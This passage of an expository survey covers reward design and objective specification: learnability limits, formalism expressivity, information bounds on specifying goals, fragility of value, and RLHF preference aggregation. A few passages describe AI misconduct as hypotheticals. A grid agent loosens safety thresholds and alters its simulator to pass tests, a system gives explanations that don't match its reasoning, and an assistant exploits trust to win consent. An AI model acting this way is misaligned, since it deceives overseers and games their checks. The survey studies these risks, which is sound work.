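The proof relies on pairs of environments that an agent can't tell apart in time. Suppose a robot with the goal "F office" stands in front of a red lever and a blue lever. In one building, each pull of the red lever opens the office door with probability p, and each pull of the blue lever locks the robot in for good with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the other building, the levers are swapped. In either building, a robot that always pulls the correct lever is certain to reach the office eventually,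 and one that always pulls the other lever is certain to fail.

Until something happens, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in. After N pulls, the chance that anything has happened is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, even if someone resets the robot whenever it gets locked in. Yang and colleagues derive from this that the robot needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pulls. To be 90% sure of finding a good policy, it needs at least 161 pulls if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of pulls is enough to guarantee success. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on an environment like this, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the experience needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

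Discounted rewards avoid the problem. If p is tiny, the door will probably open so late that opening it earns almost no reward, so the robot loses little by choosing the wrong lever. Under "F office", choosing the wrong lever loses the full value of the goal, however long the right one takes to open the door.

Palasamudram and colleagues (2026) show that, even without such a guarantee, an algorithm can learn an optimal policy in the long run with probability 1. They study goals of reaching a target state, because the core of any LTL problem reduces to one of these. Their algorithm could calculate how much experience it needed from the smallest transition probability in the environment, but that probability is unknown. It therefore tries 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, gathering more experience in each round. Eventually the guess falls below the true value. The permitted error also halves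 in each round, until it is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best. After that, any deterministic policy within the permitted error is exactly optimal. The permitted chance of failure halves too, so these chances have a finite sum, and with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

The algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies from some round onwards, but nobody can tell which round that is without knowing more about the environment. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically settled by the second round. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the achievable success rate only began to converge around round 16, so it had found an optimal policy long before it could show this. Palasamudram and colleagues add that the algorithm must build an explicit model of the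 environment, and that practical use will depend on extending the approach to methods that don't build one.

### Scoring the overall pattern of behaviour

Ordinary rewards score a policy by a weighted sum of its occupancy measure (the discounted time it spends taking each action in each state). Another way to go beyond them is to score the policy by some other function of that measure.

Scoring a policy by the squared difference between the discounted steps it spends in each room solves the home-room problem, in which the two-room robot should always have the same home room but either room will do. Both home-room policies spend 1.5 discounted steps in one room and 0.5 in the other, while both unwanted policies spend 1 in each. The home-room policies therefore score 1 and the unwanted ones score 0, which is the ranking that no reward could produce.

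That function is convex, so maximising it favours extremes. A designer who wants balance can negate it, which makes it concave. This also makes optimisation easier, because a concave function of the occupancy measure has no inferior peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. A convex function can have a peak at every corner of the set of possible occupancy measures.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) lists other useful concave objectives, including spreading visits as evenly as possible, matching an expert's occupancy measure, and staying within safety limits. In general, no fixed reward is equivalent to these objectives, and the best policy may have to be random. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a reward that changes with the policy. In each round, it estimates the current occupancy measure and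 rewards each action in each state by how much taking that action there slightly more often would improve the objective.

With the balance objective, a robot that always goes to the storeroom would get a reward of −2 for every step there and +2 for every step in the office. If it then moved to the office permanently, the signs would reverse. A robot maximizing any one of these rewards would go to a single room, but choosing at random among the policies from all the rounds balances its time between the two rooms on average.

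Lin and colleagues prove that the best version of their algorithm gets within ε of the best score, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies it searches, after a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many runs, as it does with ordinary rewards. The proof assumes that a fairly small set of known features describes how the environment behaves. Most earlier guarantees of this kind covered environments small enough to list state by state.

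As with the robot that had two clients, balance on average does not guarantee balance within each run. The robot that never leaves its starting room scores perfectly on the balance objective because it is equally likely to start in either room.

### Variety as a response to uncertainty

A language model trained to give correct answers may learn to give only one of them, because a reward for correctness is no higher for varied answers than for repeated ones. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that variety makes sense when the designer isn't sure which reward is right. For example, a request may have several good answers, only one of which will suit the user.

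Their method replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions. The model gives several answers, and the objective is the score of the best answer under each reward function, averaged over the distribution. Averaging and taking the best answer are both necessary. Averaging alone is the same as using one average reward, and taking the best answer under a single reward function still leaves some deterministic policy optimal.

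Suppose A and B are correct answers and C is wrong. The reward function gives 1 point for A only or for B only, each with probability 1/2. The model gives two answers. The table compares this objective with a common alternative, which gives 1 point for either correct answer plus a bonus of half the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its answers are.

| Policy | Chance that an answer is correct | Reward plus entropy bonus | Best of two answers, averaged over both reward functions |
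|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A or B, equally often | 1 | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| A, B or C, equally often | 2/3 | 1.22 | 0.56 |

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when any number of reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different answer, the only optimal policy gives all of those answers equally often. Two answers per attempt are enough for this result, though more can speed up training. Under the entropy bonus, the best policy still gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time.

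They also criticise entropy bonuses for ranking varied policies above more accurate ones, and say that their own objective avoids this because its gradient always points towards higher reward and more variety. But in the table, their objective also ranks the policy that is wrong a third of the time above the one that is always right. That ranking makes sense if the user will see both answers and only one of A and B will suit them, but not if the user will see one answer and either would do.

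The method has been worked out for single-step problems, such as answering one prompt, and GX-Chen and colleagues report good results on language-model reasoning. Its main drawback is that someone has to supply the distribution over reward functions. To spread a model's answers over all the correct ones, the designer needs a way to distinguish one correct answer from another.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

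Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, which they call formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs, counting each formalism paired with itself. Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. These examples illustrate their differences:

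| Formalism | A task it can express | A task it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Use each action in exactly one of two states | Never leave the landing, with every risk of leaving equally bad |
| LTL | Never leave the landing, with every risk of leaving equally bad | Rank three deterministic policies strictly when nothing is random |
| Long-run average reward | Never leave the landing, with every risk of leaving equally bad | Prefer one of two routes that end in the same endless loop |
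| Reward plus a term for how random the actions are | Make an equal mix of three actions the only best policy | Use each action in exactly one of two states |
| Any function of the expected return | Reach a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more | Make an equal mix of three actions the only best policy |

Some more expressive formalisms get their power from devices that nobody could use. One applies an arbitrary function to the return of each run. It can express any scoring of runs, because a designer can choose rewards that give every possible run a different return, and the function can map each return to the right score. This requires infinitely precise numbers. Another formalism applies an arbitrary function to the expected returns of many separate rewards. To match every function of the occupancy measure, it needs a reward for each combination of state, action and next state,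 or 46,656 rewards for the coffee grid.

Designers may not need the most expressive formalisms. Subramani and colleagues note that when only finitely many runs are possible, a score for each run can express any ranking of outcomes that satisfies the continuity and independence axioms. They ask whether more expressive formalisms offer much beyond that. They would for a designer who must keep the probability of a collision below a firm limit, but many others could manage with a score for each run.

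They concluded in 2023 that no formalism was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with the techniques then available. They hadn't studied optimisation themselves, and only suspected that the most expressive formalisms were intractable. The 2026 algorithms have made particular formalisms easier to use, but each covers only a narrow range of goals. Lin and colleagues' method requires a concave objective, so it doesn't cover the home-room task. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm maximises the chance of reaching a target, so it can't rank four deliveries above three unless the designer adds something to the objective. Parac and colleagues' method is still limited to what a finite number of stages can record.

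Better techniques won't help optimize objectives in the most expressive formalisms. If an objective can give any score to any policy, you can't infer one policy's score from the others, so the only way to find the best is to try them all. With 108 positions and four moves, the coffee grid has about 10^65 deterministic policies, even counting only those without memory. Markov rewards avoid this search because an algorithm can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Abel and Ho observe that much of the history of rewards has more to do with this ease of computation than with expressiveness.

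### Goals that depend on more than outcomes

A richer formalism removes some of the limits on Markov rewards, as the cleaning robot and the home-room task show. Other limits apply to every objective defined on outcomes, meaning the possible runs and their probabilities.

One limit is that a reward can't separate policies that differ only in states the agent never visits. Subramani and colleagues prove that even an arbitrary ranking of occupancy measures can't do this, so reward machines and LTL formulas can't either.

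When the designer doesn't know which door locks, an objective that depends only on what the robot does also cannot express the instruction to stay able to return to the hall. To express it, the objective must take into account what would happen if the robot tried the door.

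## How much would a designer have to write down?

The two-room robot's reward function took four numbers to write down. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a minimum number of bits that a designer would have to write down for a far more capable agent in a far more complicated world.

### A lower bound in bits

In this model, the designer's true reward scores every outcome between −1 and 1. An outcome is a complete record of what happens. For a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, the record would include every future request, log and test result. The designer sends the agent a message about the true reward, such as program code, a written constitution or a set of human judgements, and the agent turns this message into a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy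 with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as anything with a true score below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between the average true scores of two robots. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It has no information about its environment or its goal, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function. It has detailed knowledge of its environment but the wrong goal, and it might rearrange the whole world to no purpose.

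To reach the threshold on average, the proxy reward must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, b)

D(V, b) = V × log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

V is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true score from expertly maximising a random reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that score. A fully informed agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might be in. The highest such probability for any outcome is p, which Marklund and colleagues call attainability.

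Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then D is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits, and the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel saved as plain text. If the designer only answers questions like "which of these two runs is better?", they have to answer at least 2.3 million of them, because each answer carries at most one bit.

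### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues also prove the result for a toy case that shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome has an independent 1% chance of being safe (scoring 1) and is otherwise unsafe (scoring 0), and the outcomes are divided at random into a million piles. The environment makes only one pile attainable, and the designer has to write the message before anyone knows which one.

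The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable pile, so for an average score of 0.5, the proxy must rank a safe outcome top in half of the piles. A blind guess is right 1% of the time, and raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per pile. Information about one pile doesn't help with the others, so a million piles require at least 2.33 million bits. Concentrating the information on some of the piles doesn't reduce the total. Naming a safe outcome with certainty takes 6.6 bits, so getting half the piles exactly right and guessing at the rest would take 3.3 bits per pile on average.

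### What would make the message too long

Few designers would be put off by writing the equivalent of a short novel, but Marklund and colleagues call the amount "prohibitive" because they have much larger inputs in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the grid's coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes, since any particular one will probably be unattainable. The table shows how the bound changes with its inputs when the threshold is fixed at 0.5.

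| Attainability (p) | Baseline (b) | Minimum message |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a million | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a million | One in 2^(8 trillion) | 500,000 terabytes |

Only the last row is clearly more than a designer could write down, and it requires safe outcomes to be almost inconceivably rare. A terabyte is the length of the complete record, but the bound counts only the information the designer must give to pick out some safe record. If 1% of the attainable records are safe, seven bits are enough to pick one, however long each record is. The total can also grow without limit as p shrinks, so the conclusion depends heavily on p.

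That in turn depends on the assumption that every outcome's score is independent of every other's. Under this assumption, an agent told that a year without blackouts is good would learn nothing about an otherwise identical year in which one more email arrived. Real reward functions are short because they ignore such differences. For example, a designer who writes "one point per parcel" has scored an unlimited number of different days.

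Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which the outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same score, and the scores of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group. They argue that p would still be tiny. Their argument assumes that nothing in the environment is random and that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, so a group is no easier to reach than any one of its outcomes.

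The size of the bound depends mostly on this last assumption. If a group instead contains ten million records, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is over 99.99%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. Records that differ only in which emails arrived seem closer to this case, because the environment will allow some versions and rule out others.

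The grid example gives Marklund and colleagues a partial answer. "A year with few outages" sounds like one group, but it includes years in which the agent reduced outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and passed its tests by altering the simulator. Those years carry a risk of catastrophic blackout. The groups that deserve a single score may therefore be much smaller than the groups people would naturally describe, and nobody has measured how small they are.

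### Weaker optimisation and later questions

The bound applies to an agent that pushes its proxy reward to the maximum. Marklund and colleagues also consider one that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a harmless default)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far the agent's choice of policies departs from the default. They prove that for any message length, even a fraction of a bit, there is some proxy and some λ with which the agent does better than the default. The only condition is that some of the default policies might turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't tell a designer how to find λ, and the improvement might be very small. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for drifting from its pretrained version, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also note that a model deployed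 after such training doesn't explicitly maximise any reward, and they leave open whether their result applies to it.

The message would also be shorter if the designer could send part of it later. In the toy case, the designer has to send information about a million piles only because nobody yet knows which one is attainable. An agent that asked after finding out would need information about only that pile, or about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues list feedback and questions during operation as possible remedies but don't analyse them. Questions would help only if the agent asked them before acting and the designer could judge the outcomes it described.

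### One wrong entry

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the worry that a slightly wrong description of human values could lead to a terrible result the "fragility of value". Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this worry without counting bits in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They suppose researchers can guarantee that an agent's values match human values in all but a small share of the world's states, and ask how small that share must be.

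In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction that two trains are approaching. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three settings out of four, but it will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues call a set of values catastrophic if ever stronger optimisation is certain to drive human value to its minimum. They prove that if people consider no state perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic set of values can pass the test whenever it allows even one wrong state. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so to rule out catastrophic values, the test would have to detect disagreement on a single setting,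 less than one in a million of them.

The requirement is looser if people regard many states as perfect. A catastrophe then requires the agent's values to be wrong about the worst state and every perfect one, since otherwise the agent might settle on a perfect state. If people considered a tenth of the states perfect, agreement on a little over 90% of states would rule out a catastrophe, though not milder failures. Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous world, some catastrophic values pass the test however strict it is.

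These results show that a disastrous error can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. The error has to be very particular, giving the worst state the highest possible value. Marklund and colleagues' bound avoids this objection because it concerns average performance, but it needs the independence assumption. Both papers favour limiting how hard an agent optimises. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, agents that choose at random from some top fraction of their options. With 20 switches and a single wrong entry, an agent choosing at random from the 1% of settings it rates highest would cause the crash about once in 10,000 times, while a full optimiser would cause it every time.

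### Contracts have gaps too

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with those of the person who hired it, but in practice nobody can write one.

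Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts are incomplete, most of which have a counterpart in reward design. The parties may fail to think of a circumstance, as a designer may fail to foresee a side effect. They may decide that covering an unlikely event isn't worth the lawyers' fees, just as a designer stops adding terms when the engineering becomes too expensive. Contract terms that depend on facts no court could verify are useless, as are rewards for behavior that no known training method can teach. The parties may also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then or let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*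 (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, whose possible outputs are too numerous to list.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps. One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It leaves out that the peas mustn't be rotten and that the seller is excused if a hurricane destroys the crop. Law and custom supply these terms, and the authors propose building AI systems that can use the same sources to fill the gaps in their own instructions.

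Current language models can probably list the unwritten terms of the pea contract easily. But a court can also enforce those terms, so a seller who delivers rotten peas may lose the $200. If an agent cares only about its reward, an implied term affects its behaviour only when breaking the term affects the reward. The designer therefore still needs something that enforces unwritten terms as a court does.

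*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that allows for what the designer left out. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind when writing it. If the designer was thinking only of grass and gravel, the reward is poor evidence about any other terrain, so the agent plans cautiously when it encounters one. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce side effects and reward hacking. The designer has less to write down, but the method relies on the agent detecting that a situation is new in a way that matters.

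### Specifications that go out of date

Even if a designer covered every circumstance that could arise at the time, new ones would arise later. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed specification of values, whether a reward function, a constitution or a learned model of preferences, will eventually fit badly because a capable system changes the world that the specification was written for. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean giving clear explanations or giving accurate ones, and the original specification doesn't distinguish between them because the developers didn't need to when they wrote it.

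Spizzirri combines this with two older philosophical claims. David Hume held that facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, and Isaiah Berlin held that some values have no common measure. Each of the three problems has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. For example, a designer can respect Berlin's point by keeping several objectives separate, but the meaning of those objectives will change as the system operates.

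The best reply is that developers can keep updating the specification. Spizzirri partly accepts this, but objects that each round of retraining produces another fixed target. This shows that a specification will always be somewhat out of date, but not that it will be inadequate. Spizzirri allows that fixed specifications are often good enough for narrow tools under outside supervision, and that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable. The remaining disagreement is over whether a very capable system would exploit gaps faster than people could close them. Spizzirri proposes instead a system whose values form through continuing interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

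A fixed text can also refer to something that changes. The pea contract could set the price at $200 or at "the market price on the day of delivery", and a reward could similarly depend on what people approve of at the time. This works only if the agent can't manipulate their approval. Spizzirri describes an assistant that asks for consent before every important action, but has built up so much trust that its users agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

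### Four numbers and thirty designers

Reward designers also make mistakes when nothing unforeseeable happens. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

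The participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple solution was to give 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 29 of the 30 participants added rewards for other things, such as not being thirsty. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. When food and water were close together, 25 of the reward functions worked, but only 14 did when they were at opposite corners.

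Most participants (83%) chose numbers by asking how good each situation was, without working out what the numbers would add up to. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these numbers, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

A rough calculation shows why. Staying at the water earns about 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way there. It earns 2.7 points on the walk and about 10 points eating before it becomes thirsty, then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step.

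Booth and colleagues also found that designers fit their rewards to a particular learning algorithm without realising it. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents avoided hunger. The rankings under different discount factors or learning rates were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. One reward function led to roughly 87,000 to 102,000 hunger-free steps over the whole of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99. Of the 22 participants whose results allowed the comparison, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

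Nearly all the participants were students, and the study used a single toy task, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams. But professionals probably also work by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function that way.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Published work has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and developed eight checks for reward functions. One check is whether the reward function ranks two runs in the order that people would clearly agree on. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail for this test, seven gave the crash the higher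 score.

A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 100 points for progress over a whole trip and loses 20 for a collision. Driving halfway and crashing earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while staying parked earns 0.

A larger penalty of 100 points corrects the ranking, because the crash now scores −50, but another of the checks shows that the penalty is still far too small. If two trips in three end in a crash halfway, the average score is (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0, the same as for staying parked, so the reward favours driving if the car crashes on fewer than two trips in three. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can average a million kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be 10 million points.

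None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

One reason researchers use small crash penalties is that a car still learning to drive crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But all eight teams that described how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward depended on ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as on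 results.

These failures are different from the one Marklund and colleagues describe, because they weren't caused by a limit on how much the designers could write down. Correcting the collision penalty means changing one number, and a few minutes of arithmetic would have revealed the problem.

### Starting from objectives

Checking a reward by hand gets harder as the task grows. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, and described some of those as impractical to apply by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, but the measure is only as reliable as the preferences the person states.

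*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for writing the reward correctly in the first place. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, so the designer replaces them with trip duration, which a computer can measure. An algorithm then uses a causal diagram to select the set of measurements that takes the fewest resources to collect and still accounts for all the others. This prevents the reward from counting the same thing twice.

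The last step sets the weights by having a person choose the better trip in each of a series of hypothetical pairs. Suppose only time and money matter, and the person values an hour at somewhere between $0 and $64. The first question might be whether a trip that is an hour shorter but costs $32 more is better. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to a width of $1. With more measurements, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

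Six answers carry six bits, far fewer than 2.3 million. Six bits are enough because the procedure assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known measurements, so the person only has to supply the weights. Anything missing from the list of measurements gets a weight of zero, and no question about time and money will reveal the omission. In their example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure of collisions, but a car could hit a pedestrian at low speed without much acceleration.

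Shi and Knox also count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, because the procedure only asks about weights that are still possible. But this means that a wrong answer permanently rules out the correct weights, and no later answer can reveal the mistake. Their paper contains proofs about efficiency but no trial with real designers, so it is too early to say whether the procedure would have helped Booth and colleagues' participants.

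### Choices outside the reward function

A designer also communicates a goal through decisions that don't look like part of the reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) discusses several of these decisions, with self-driving cars as one example.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent considers consequences. With a very short horizon, a car may learn to slam on the brakes just before every stop sign. With a very long one, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for busy junctions miles away, which annoys other drivers and can cause accidents. The discount factor strongly affects this horizon. At 0.9 per step, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full value, and at 0.99 it counts for about 60%. The same list of rewards can therefore define two quite different tasks, depending on the discount factor.

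Designers also decide what the agent observes. A car could watch pedestrians' eyes to predict who is about to step into the road, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone. The second is much easier to train, but the car then can't respond to where a pedestrian is looking, even if its reward penalises every collision correctly.

The boundary of the system is the hardest of these choices to get right, because the agent can change things outside it. A designer might treat a video app as a problem involving one viewer and a fixed library of videos, with a reward for viewing time. Once the app is running, video makers notice what it recommends and may turn to outrage and conspiracy theories to attract attention. The library no longer matches the designer's assumption, although the reward function hasn't changed. Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback. A longer horizon won't help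 if the designer's model of the world leaves out the video makers.

Adding agents can create further effects of this kind. Gilbert and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly cut the stock market's value by a trillion dollars.

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers publish a Reward Report for each system and keep it up to date. It would state what the system optimises, which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them, what they included in the environment, and when they will review these decisions. Developers would also measure behaviour that the reward function doesn't cover, so that regulators and other outsiders have some evidence about what the designer left out.

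## Can the reward be learned from people instead?

More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study got a four-number reward wrong. But people who can't write a good reward can often recognise good behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare pairs of answers, or short clips of behaviour, and say which they prefer. Developers train a network called a reward model to predict these choices, and use its scores as the reward.

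### From choices to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

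Suppose people prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best fit gives A a reward ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, A's reward is about 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C nine times out of ten, although nobody has compared the two.

This prediction depends on a single score underlying every choice, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption. Under the model, someone who picks B when A has the higher score has made a random error. That is reasonable if everyone is estimating the same thing, such as which of two translations is more accurate, but less so if people want different things.

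### When no score fits

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes a cycle of preferences among three answers that breaks the assumption. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Odds of 2 to 1 require the winner to score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser. Adding these gaps around the cycle would put A's score 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

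Three people produce this cycle if one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

As *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the fitted reward then depends on which pairs people compared. If they compared only A with B and B with C, A would get the highest score, and the model would predict that A beats C 80% of the time, although A actually loses to C two times in three.

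*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites a proof that large collections of preferences almost certainly contain a cycle. Many of these cycles may do little harm, though. When the majorities in a cycle of three answers are 55% instead of 67%, giving all three the same score reduces accuracy, on the measure that training uses, by less than a tenth as much.

The tradeoff in the paper's title concerns how a reward model represents answers. The model turns an answer into a list of features, then computes a score from them. Part of its excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts than someone who knew every percentage, comes from differences between answers that the features don't capture. The rest comes from cases where the features do distinguish the answers but no single score can reproduce people's preferences between them.

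Suppose the model has only one feature, and it has the same value for A and C, so the two answers must have equal scores. Together they beat B half the time, so the data as the model represents it contains no cycle, and all the loss is of the first kind. Adding a second feature that separates A from C removes this loss but brings back the cycle, so all the loss is now of the second kind. Either way, the model's best prediction is 50% for every pair.

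The paper proves a lower bound on each part. As the features become richer, the first bound falls and the second rises. In experiments with people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of dimensions. Extra features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a model need not use them, so this result probably arose because the models were hard to fit in practice. It is more certain that better features can't remove the loss caused by cycles. This also holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

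### Adding up different people

Fitted scores can go against the majority even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to both B and C. But if everyone compares every pair, B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, at about 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

This happens because, when all pairs are equally common in the data, the fit ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. B wins 70%, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. It isn't obviously wrong here, since two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

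Pairwise comparisons can also hide disagreement. If half of a group rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such groups, and that identifying them requires people to rank three or more answers at a time. In this example, B would be in the middle of every ranking.

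### Scoring a better answer lower

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows a failure that is harder to defend, in which a reward model can rank one answer below another even though every judge prefers the first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies this to training in which written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the judges.

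Suppose people decide two-thirds of the comparisons by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's helpfulness and its harm. Developers first fit the model to answers P, Q and R.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Q | 300 | 101 | 0.47 |
| R | 400 | 201 | 0.94 |
| S (not yet in the data) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

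The two principles rank P, Q and R in opposite orders, and the scores that best fit this disagreement rise in equal steps. Helpfulness rises by 300 and then by 100, but harm rises by 100 each time, so the best weighted sum gives no weight to helpfulness and a positive weight to harm. S is more helpful and less harmful than P, so it is better on both principles, but it scores lower. If the developers add all the comparisons involving S, the weights shift a little, but S still ranks below P because the two answers are so similar that comparing them has little effect on the fit.

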